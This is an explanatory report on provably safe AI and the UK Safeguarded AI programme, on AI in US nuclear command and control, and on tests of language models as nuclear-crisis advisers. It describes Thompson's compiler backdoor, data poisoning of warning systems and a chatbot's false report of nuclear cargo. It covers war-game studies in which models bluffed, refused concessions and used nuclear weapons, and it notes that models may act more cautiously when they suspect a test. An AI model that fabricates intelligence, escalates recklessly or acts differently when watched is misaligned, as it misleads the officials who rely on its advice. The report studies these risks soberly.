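Some researchers want to apply proofs far beyond software. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark 2023), written with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes building powerful AI only if it provably meets requirements humans have set. The paper calls this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Its main argument is that even an extremely intelligent system cannot prove something false, so people could use an AI they did not understand as long as it supplied a proof that each action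 it recommended was safe. The paper also holds that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define what the AI must not do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a related approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that some harm will occur less than once in a million uses. Above a certain level of risk or capability, developers would have to supply evidence that a system was safe, and regulators would not have to show that it was dangerous.

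Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that we have no complete set of rules for the real world. A programming language has exact rules that a proof can use, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing comparable. Even with such rules, engineers would need accurate data about the world's initial state. Dickson noted that practical engineers had known about these limits for decades.

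Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. One commenter, apparently Omohundro since he refers to "Max and my approach", pointed out that engineers can still design their own systems to be easy to verify and ignore the rest. seL4 is an example. But engineers cannot design the weather, the human body or an enemy. The same commenter predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a doctorate by 2026, and it has. Another commenter, a keen supporter of programs that carry their own proofs, agreed with Dickson that the larger proposals were "wildly unrealistic".

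The objection is strongest in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the necessary models would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but denied that it could replace other work on AI safety.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warned that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". That could happen, but engineers are much more likely to leave out something physicists already know, just as the designers of the Thule radar left out the Moon.

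The better answer to Dickson is that a model does not have to be complete, because it can deliberately include more possibilities than the real system has. For example, engineers can assume that the wind may blow from any direction at up to 100 kilometres an hour, and prove that a drone will stay inside a fenced area in all those conditions, without having to predict the wind. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes research on models of this kind. Ammann's plan would add a monitor to detect when conditions fall outside the model, and a simpler backup controller that could then take over.

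This works when people can set believable limits on what might happen. The proof may not apply when it is needed if the limits are too narrow, and no design will pass if they are too wide. An engineer can set limits for wind from weather records, but no similar record exists for the decoys in a future missile attack or for everything an unfamiliar protein might do inside a cell.

### The British programme changes course

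Safeguarded AI is the largest test of these ideas described here. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed it with £59 million. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each proposed action against a model and a specification.

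The programme has since cut back much of that plan. In November 2025 it dropped a strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway and thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. According to Ammann, the £18 million for that strand went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

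ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the plan had assumed companies might not make risky AI openly available, which proved false. Ammann adds that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time to matter. The programme now puts cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA has since offered money to build verified components and to attack them. Dalrymple is now an adviser, Fisher of HACMS runs ARIA, and the programme will end in late 2027.

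For now, ARIA has moved the programme to the area where critics and supporters already agreed that proofs work. ARIA does not say it made this move because Dickson was right about physics. Work on the mathematics of physical models continues, and ARIA still hopes to return to energy and medicine.

### Chips, insiders and tools

Even a perfect specification cannot protect a program from faults in the machine it runs on. In June 1980, a failing chip caused NORAD's screens to show false missile warnings, and a proof about the software would still have been valid. Engineers can also verify a chip's design, but that does not stop an individual chip from wearing out or a supplier from delivering a different one.

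Insiders can compromise a verified system even when its proof is correct. Someone with access can install an unverified version of the software, change the list of people allowed to give orders, or connect a cable that the designers left out of their model. Ammann points out that people relying on a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. Digital signatures can show whether anyone has altered the program since it was verified, but someone has to guard the signing keys.

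The tools that build the software are harder to inspect. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide an attack in a compiler. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. A careful reader would find this change in the compiler's source code, so the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a new copy of itself. Once this compiler has been built, the attacker can delete both changes from the source code. Anyone who reads the source of the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one will pass the attack on.

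The proof about seL4's binary code is a good defence against this attack because it compares the compiler's output with the C source code, and would fail if the compiler had added a secret password. But people relying on the proof must trust the proof checker, which is also a compiled program running on a computer. They can reduce the risk by keeping the checker small enough for a person to read, and by running the same proof through a second checker written by different people with different tools. An attacker would then have to corrupt both checkers so that they accept the same false proof.

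This precaution becomes more important if AI does most of the work. If one model writes the program, the specification, the proof and both checkers, a misunderstanding about what the customer wanted could affect all of them, and the two checkers might share a bug. Using separately built checkers would deal with the bug, but they could not detect the misunderstanding because it would be in the specification itself. An officer who knew how tests worked at the launch site would have a better chance of noticing that a key turned on Monday still counted on Thursday.

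## AI in nuclear command and control today

American officers want AI in almost every part of the system that controls nuclear weapons, except the decision to fire them. Most of the uses they have described are still only planned. Computers have sorted radar and satellite data for decades, but mainly by following rules that people wrote. AI that learns from examples has a much shorter record in this work.

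### What Strategic Command has asked for

The official US review of nuclear policy in 2018 did not mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts this omission with a 2025 promise by US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American nuclear forces, to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said publicly that he wanted AI to help make the nuclear command and control network harder to disrupt and decisions faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). He admitted that STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in bringing its data together, because they came in different formats. A month later, in remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear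 Arsenal* (2025), Cotton said that if a president told him what needed to be done, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He added that STRATCOM did not have, and never would have, anything like the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued to make the request. He says in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll counts AI among the things the Pentagon is adding while it replaces its missiles, submarines and bombers and modernises NC3.

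Speeches like these are poor evidence of which systems are in use. In 2024 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI in the war with Iran. The only nuclear example they gave was cyber security for NC3. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, likewise finds that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the points where the critical decisions are made.

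Old equipment is one reason AI is being added slowly. At a February 2025 workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), thirty specialists noted that much of the American system is too outdated to run current AI. They knew of no official guidance for judging proposals to add it, and saw the delay as a chance to write some.

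### Sensing and warning

The early-warning satellites of the 1970s already used automatic pattern recognition to pick out a missile's heat from the background. Such programs identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to an operator to check. NORAD has since added Pathfinder, which according to Mishra and Reiner combines data from more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors. NORAD used to hold these data in separate systems, so nobody could see them all together.

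Other tools are at an earlier stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses speed, shape and altitude to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI for a similar purpose.

If such a filter keeps a false track, officers can check the track against other sensors, but if the filter discards a real one before anyone sees it, they have nothing to check. Designers could have the software mark doubtful tracks instead of removing them, although this would leave some of the clutter the filter was meant to remove.

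Merging sensor data can also make false alarms harder to recognise. Officers recognised those of 1979 and 1980 by comparing NORAD's display with the sensors' data. A single picture drawn from 300 sensors is easier to read, but officers can make that comparison only if they can still call up each sensor's data and have practised doing so.

Agahi also suggests using AI to spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor, which is one of the better proposals. A program with a model of how attacks develop would probably have flagged the erratic missile counts on SAC's screen in June 1980. But a real attacker would probably jam or blind some sensors first, and their readings would look faulty too. Software trained only on peacetime breakdowns might advise officers to ignore those sensors just as the attack began.

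Recognising an attack is also harder than recognising a missile, because it depends on political and military circumstances that may be missing from the software's data. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and point out connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool could rate an ambiguous track as more likely to be an attack because of an intelligence report that the enemy was preparing for war. An officer would need to see both pieces of evidence, not just a high combined score, to notice that neither showed an attack.

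### Learning about attacks that have never happened

Countries regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, so software can learn what a single launch looks like. If a detector caught all 300 launches in a test, engineers could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 1% of similar launches, because a detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). No number of test launches supports a similar figure for a mass attack, because the estimate applies only to launches like those in the test.

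An opponent also controls part of the evidence. American analysts learn what Russian or Chinese missiles look like largely by watching those countries' tests, and either country could make its wartime missiles behave differently. AI adds newer weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists notes that changes too small for a person to notice can make a system misread its input, and that an attacker can tamper with its training data. A state planning an attack would want the software to miss its missiles, while somebody hoping to provoke a war between two other countries would want it to raise a false alarm.

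Even specialists often cannot explain why an AI system gave a particular output. Hays wants NC3 software to show the steps behind each assessment, but concedes that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable. During an alert, the most useful explanation would be one that an officer could check within a minute, such as which satellite detected the heat and when.

### Networks, cyber defence and maintenance

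In 2025 Major General Ty Neuman proposed using AI to choose the fastest and safest route for the President's orders to the forces. Neuman plans future equipment for the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. He said that signals would be going "in 100 different directions" and that a human operator could not tell which routes the enemy had compromised.

By the same reasoning, the operator could not tell whether the software had chosen well. As long as the message still carried its authentication codes, a bad route could delay an order, lose it or expose it to the enemy, but could not turn it into a different order. Routing mistakes therefore mostly threaten the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

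Hays warns that software that rearranges communications during an attack could leave out people who ought to be taking part, giving some of their authority to whoever remained connected. If such software had classified the line to NORAD as unsafe and cut it on 3 June 1980, SAC's officers could not have telephoned to check whether the missiles on their screen were real.

Participants in the 2025 workshop thought AI might also help confirm who had sent a message. A mistake here would be much worse than a bad route, because the system might accept a forged order or refuse a real one. A code is either valid or not, so a formally verified program is better suited to checking it than an AI that estimates how genuine a signal looks.

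DARPA has been developing software agents that would protect military networks without waiting for a person. They could find an intrusion and restore service faster than any human team. But traffic on a command network will change in a crisis, and an agent might mistake the change for an attack and shut down a healthy link. If every command post used the same agent, they might all lose their links at once, a common-cause failure produced by the defence itself. Giving each agent control over only a small part of the network would help. Hays's highest class of risk includes software that detects a forged signal and automatically triggers retaliation.

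Specialists agree most readily on using AI for maintenance. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wants AI to analyse past records, predict which equipment will fail and schedule repairs before it does. If a prediction is wrong, technicians replace a sound part or overlook a worn one, but they can limit the harm by continuing their usual inspections. They should still avoid taking every radar of one type out of service because of a single forecast.

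### Planning, advice and launch

Workshop participants considered planning, targeting and advising leaders to be among the riskier uses of AI. A planning program needs accurate data on both sides' weapons, on geography and on likely threats, and an error in any of these would affect the options presented to a president. The president could reject a bad option but would have no way to notice that the software had left out a better one. Officers can spend months checking a war plan written in peacetime, but they could not do this for a plan that software had adapted in two minutes, as Cotton hopes it will.

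Hays imagines more ambitious tools that would model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an opponent's reactions and suggest options that leaders had overlooked. Correll also wants AI for decision support and wargaming. No nuclear-armed country has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so there is no real case to test a simulation of its reaction against. Leaders would have to take such forecasts largely on trust, but the suggested options may still be useful because leaders can judge them on their merits. Public sources do not show whether the United States uses language models anywhere in NC3.

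None of these officers proposes letting AI order a launch. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said in 2025 that a human, the President, would always make that decision.

### Whether leaders would gain time

The main benefit that Cotton and others promise is more time to think. Sensors collect far more data than analysts can read in a crisis, and Cotton spoke of terabytes that would otherwise "hit the floor". Hypothetically, if software cut the time needed to assess a warning from six minutes to one, the President would have five more minutes to question it.

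That holds only if everyone else keeps to the same timetable. Commanders might get used to quick assessments and expect quick answers. An opponent who believed that the United States could now react faster might hurry its own decisions, and both sides could end up with less time than before. The workshop's participants worried about this. As an example of the danger of haste, Hays cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988 when events moved too quickly for its crew to confirm the first indications.

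States can also gain decision time without AI, for example by keeping missile submarines far from each other's coasts or by waiting for an attack to land before responding. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing such measures with AI before buying it, and points out that AI's supposed gains in decision time and stability have not been tested against them. This is a strong objection to using AI to speed up warning and advice, but a weak one to using it for maintenance or for finding broken sensors, where people can check the results over days or weeks.

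### Russia and China

Little is publicly known about China's plans. Experts at the workshop thought that its armed forces were moving towards what Chinese writers call intelligent warfare, under an increasingly centralised command, but they said opinion in China was divided. President Xi Jinping has gathered so much power that a lot would depend on whether he trusted a machine's judgement.

American AI could influence China's nuclear choices even if it stayed outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). China hides part of its nuclear force on mobile launchers, and software that searched satellite images for them would make that force easier to destroy. China might respond with AI that tracked the searchers and helped the launchers hide, or with plans to fire sooner. Using AI to hide the launchers would be much safer for everyone.

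Even less is public about AI in Russia's nuclear command. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet design, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Russian automation of nuclear launch as something that could happen. Hays advises the United States to expect both rivals to add more AI to their systems. Secrecy about this is itself dangerous, because a government may assume that its enemy has connected warning sensors directly to missiles.

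### Promises to keep a human in the loop

In nuclear command and control, a human in the loop is a person who must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control that decision. Scharre and Depp had argued for such a commitment earlier that year and welcomed it as a valuable first step that left much work to do. With China's agreement, all of the five long-established nuclear powers except Russia had made statements of this kind. The statements are political, and the governments have not agreed what human control requires in practice.

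American law is also fairly indefinite. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three things to protect: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. But it sets no test that a new system has to pass. The principle of human action also applies only after the President has decided, so it would still be met if a president ordered a strike because an AI had misread a satellite image and people carried out the order.

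In 2025, STRATCOM made its own, broader pledge to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decision. Those actions ought to include assessing a warning, but the pledge does not specify which actions are critical or what the human has to do.

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly also adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might require two officers to look at unprocessed data from two kinds of sensor before a warning could reach the President. Inspectors could check compliance by watching an exercise, which they could not do with a general promise to keep humans in control.

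### Why a human is not enough, and what a review would examine

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, accepts that people must keep authority over nuclear weapons but says this is not enough. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, it argues that AI can influence a president's decisions even if nobody installs it in the launch system. Governments are adopting AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which shape how leaders see a threat. A human decision may provide little control if AI has prepared the assessment behind it, or has made events move so fast that people need AI to keep up.

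Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who speak of a human in the loop have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. But Petrov could weigh the computer's conclusion against the satellite picture and his own doubts about a new system. An officer who received only a finished assessment, from software with a good record, would have less reason to doubt it. Hays finds that nominal oversight often breaks down under time pressure and automation bias. He would design the screens to encourage reflection, for instance by showing several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, with their drawbacks, instead of a yes-or-no choice.

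The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews with AI in mind. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of how nuclear weapons and related systems might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Reviewers would have to establish where and how AI is used and what new vulnerabilities it brings. They would also have to re-examine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before relying on it.

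A review team could feed a false reading into a copy of the system and trace it from the sensor to the President's briefing, noting each point at which a person could have stopped it and what that person would have seen. If the system used AI, the team would need to repeat the exercise whenever a supplier changed the model. The team would also need both AI developers and nuclear operators because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative observes, those who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

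Reviews are more practical than treaties because a government can begin one alone and does not have to show its enemies the results, but this also means that reviews do little to reassure those enemies.

### The case for automatic retaliation

A few writers want to remove the human from the loop. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own, and they returned to the idea in 2024. They feared that faster and stealthier weapons would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give the order. An enemy who expected the president to respond too late might be tempted to strike first. If the United States fixed its response in advance and let an AI system carry it out, they argued, killing the president would not prevent retaliation.

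Perimeter rested on similar reasoning, but it was designed to act only after nuclear explosions, and it had a crew. A system meant to overcome short warning times would have to act on sensor data before any explosion, so it would be exposed to the same kinds of false alarm that officers caught in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Schwartz and Horowitz also examine how a state could use automation to bully others, which they regard as incredibly dangerous and do not recommend. Suppose that Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with nuclear attack if it intervened. NATO could doubt the threat, because carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation on Russia and break the long-standing norm against using these weapons. If Russia had handed the decision to launch to a computer, its leaders' second thoughts would no longer matter, and the threat might become believable.

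The two researchers put this scenario to members of the British Parliament and to the British public in a survey experiment. Respondents found the Russian threat more credible when automation would carry it out, and were more willing to back down. The result deserves attention because some respondents were legislators, but it measures what people say about an imaginary crisis in which they have been told that the automation exists. A real government would ask for proof, and Russia would find it hard to show that nobody in Moscow could switch the system off.

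The computer would also need an exact definition of intervention that settled ambiguous cases in advance, such as NATO aircraft straying across a border, a convoy that might be carrying medicine or ammunition, or a cyberattack that might come from a member state or from somebody posing as one. A narrow definition would let NATO help Estonia in ways that did not trigger the strike, while a broad one could start a nuclear war over a navigation error. The programmers also could not add a way to cancel the strike without weakening the threat, which is credible because the strike cannot be cancelled.

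Whether a purely defensive automatic system is worth having depends on how likely it is to fire by mistake and how much it lowers the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack. If it had one chance in 1,000 each year of firing by mistake, the risk over 30 years would be about 3%. To be worth having, it would need to lower the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than one in 1,000, even if the two disasters were equally bad. No one can measure either probability, and a new automatic system would have no track record.

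Other, much less risky measures can reduce the temptation to strike first. Missile submarines at sea are hard to destroy, and the law provides successors if a president dies. The weak point is the communications links that would carry a surviving leader's order to the submarines. AI that kept those links working would serve Lowther and McGiffin's purpose and leave people time to find out whether an attack was real.

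## Language models as advisers in a nuclear crisis

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report identified its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials checked the evidence and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

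Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every detail. In the passages that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, two sources describe armed personnel preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third source say military aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the second remark is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

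The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also gave no immediate reply, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked that the inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, get unrestricted access to the case. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers only to a "potential" hallucination, meaning a falsehood produced by a language model. It also cites press reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The senators released no evidence of their own about either case.

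### Where people could have caught the error

The chatbot was acting as an adviser, and several people had a chance to check its work. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the steps CNN described. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the military.

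The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by looking for the entry in the manifest or the intercepted message that supported the chatbot's answer. Many pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the evidence might have been ambiguous. In that case, the report should have made the doubt clear.

The second chance came when the analyst prepared the report. People who draft a report themselves usually have to go back to the evidence to word each claim, and they may notice a gap. But AI also drafted this report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. With a note at the top that a chatbot had identified the cargo, readers would have known what to check first.

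A reviewer could have stopped the report before it went out. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but CNN found that organisations used different systems and safety procedures and had no common standard for verifying AI output. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had launched a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first" and remove bureaucratic barriers to experiments.

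The officers planning the interception could also have asked for the underlying evidence before any aircraft took off. This check worked when officials eventually asked, but by then armed Americans were about to board another nuclear power's ship.

People were involved throughout, but most saw only a conclusion, without the kind of raw data that had let officers recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

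### Twenty-one simulated crises

No government has published a record of a language model advising its leaders in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have used simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

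On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and, separately, a secret action, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out nuclear exchange. Payne gave the models descriptions of these actions but not the numbers he used to rank them. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and only the side responsible was told.

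In 95% of the games both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising an alert or making a show of force. This figure is easy to misread, because it does not mean that they used nuclear weapons. The rates of actual use were lower, but still high:

| | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

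Tactical use means limited use of nuclear weapons, for example against forces in the disputed territory. The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program's accidents escalated a less extreme choice, which was a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

No model ever chose a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. When a model took a step at the nuclear level, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time. If leaders on both sides followed advice of this kind, a nuclear threat from one would probably make the other more aggressive.

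### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games against the other models and lost all four. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it much safer than it was.

Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. A deadline in the game also differs from the one a president would face. It set a last turn, known in advance, after which a losing position would be final, but it did not reduce the models' time to think. The closest real parallel is a leader who expects to lose a war, or the country's missiles, by a certain hour.

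Opposing models did not predict the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. By the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 had spent many turns threatening more than it did. Gemini pointed out this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini wrote that such empty threats might hide preparations for a strategic strike, yet still predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at a threat. A human adviser could make the same mistake, but it is a serious one for a system meant to forecast an enemy's actions. The forecasts were fairly good while the other side behaved as usual but became poor when its behaviour changed, which is when a leader would most need a warning.

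### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The others concerned arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country being advised and added sentences that increased the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave every prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, and published the roughly 380,000 answers in August 2026.

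In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, chose one most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

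The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt all matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of the prompts and Gemini on 13%. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models' bias towards particular positions in the list was too small to explain most of the variation. The researchers also used a setting that lets a model choose at random among several likely continuations. Turning it down would make the answers more uniform but no more accurate.

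An officer who asks only once will not see this variation. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs on a given question. If several officers each asked once, about four out of five would get a milder recommendation, and they might not know that the model had recommended a nuclear threat to others. If each asked five times, about two out of three would see it recommend a nuclear threat at least once (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67).

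Consistent answers do not necessarily reflect good judgement, however. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

### How much the wording matters

Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of adding two sentences, one about a threat to the country's survival and one raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The changes for the other five models were too small to distinguish from chance. A staff officer who wrote that the nation's survival was at stake could therefore unintentionally push some models towards a nuclear threat.

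Changing the country had a bigger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States, although the situations were otherwise identical. This is not necessarily a bias, because countries' nuclear policies differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and the models often mentioned China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But if an American president asked a model to predict North Korea's next move, the prediction might rest on North Korea's reputation in the model's training data, when the president needed to know whether this crisis was different.

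The language a model reasons in may also affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. Their own study used only English.

A model's answers to one kind of question also poorly predicted its answers to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Part of that result may come from making models choose from a list of options. When the researchers later let models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperation with conditions.

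### What the games can show

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but recommended their use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. This is partly because each game gave the model many chances to use them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns, independently each time, would use nuclear weapons at least once in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28). The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the games and single questions, above all an opponent who kept escalating.

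The instructions may also have contributed. Payne treats the models' tendency to act before the balance of power shifted as strong support for a theory about rising and declining states. But in one such game, Claude's explanation cited the scenario, which "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". If the model was repeating its instructions, its behaviour is weak evidence for the theory. Every game also had a winner, which gave the players a reason to avoid concessions. A real government, with cities to lose, would weigh those concessions very differently.

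The models may have guessed that nobody would die, which is a good reason not to treat the rates of nuclear use as forecasts. The results are still relevant to using models as advisers, because a real crisis would also reach the model as text, and the model might mistake it for an exercise. Tests could also understate a model's willingness to recommend nuclear use, if it suspects a safety test and behaves more cautiously than it would in use. Testers could look for these effects by giving a model the same crisis as a game, a historical exercise and a live emergency, and comparing the advice.

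People also escalate in war games, where they too know that nobody will die, so to find out whether models are worse, researchers need people to play the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their choices shifted with changes to the scenario. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models in both 2024 studies are long out of date, and developers have also released newer models than the ones Payne and Jensen and colleagues tested. The older studies matter mainly as evidence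 that unpredictable escalation has occurred in several generations of models.

The experiments are good evidence that the advice can change with the model, the wording, the country and the run. They are much weaker evidence about how often any model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. They do not show what leaders would do with the advice, because no human leader took part.

### The case for using models to explore a crisis

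Peters (2026) argues in *AI in the nuclear fight?* that AI could help leaders understand how a crisis might escalate, but insists that no responsible government can let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. Leaders need this help because they have to imagine how an enemy will interpret each move, and advisers who have worked together for years may all overlook the same possibility.

Payne's games contain some evidence for this view. In one, Claude inferred that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and it de-escalated. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the opposing side could not tell that they were unintended. Planners could replay those games to find which accidents looked most like deliberate attacks, then prepare explanations for a rival. Payne thinks simulation could be a powerful tool for strategists, provided they check it against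 what is known about human reasoning.

A model can be much less reliable and still be useful for suggesting how a crisis might escalate than for predicting what will happen. If it lists 50 ways a naval blockade could lead to nuclear war and 45 are silly, experts can discard those and still gain five ideas. They can do this months before a crisis, with time to consult historians and people who know the rival government. A forecast that the enemy will probably back down is far harder to use because there are no past cases to check it against, as was also true of the KGB's RYaN.

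Even using a language model just to list possibilities carries a risk, because if every planning staff uses the same model, they may all overlook the ones it omits. Planners should write their own list before looking at the model's, so that they add its ideas to theirs rather than merely edit its list.

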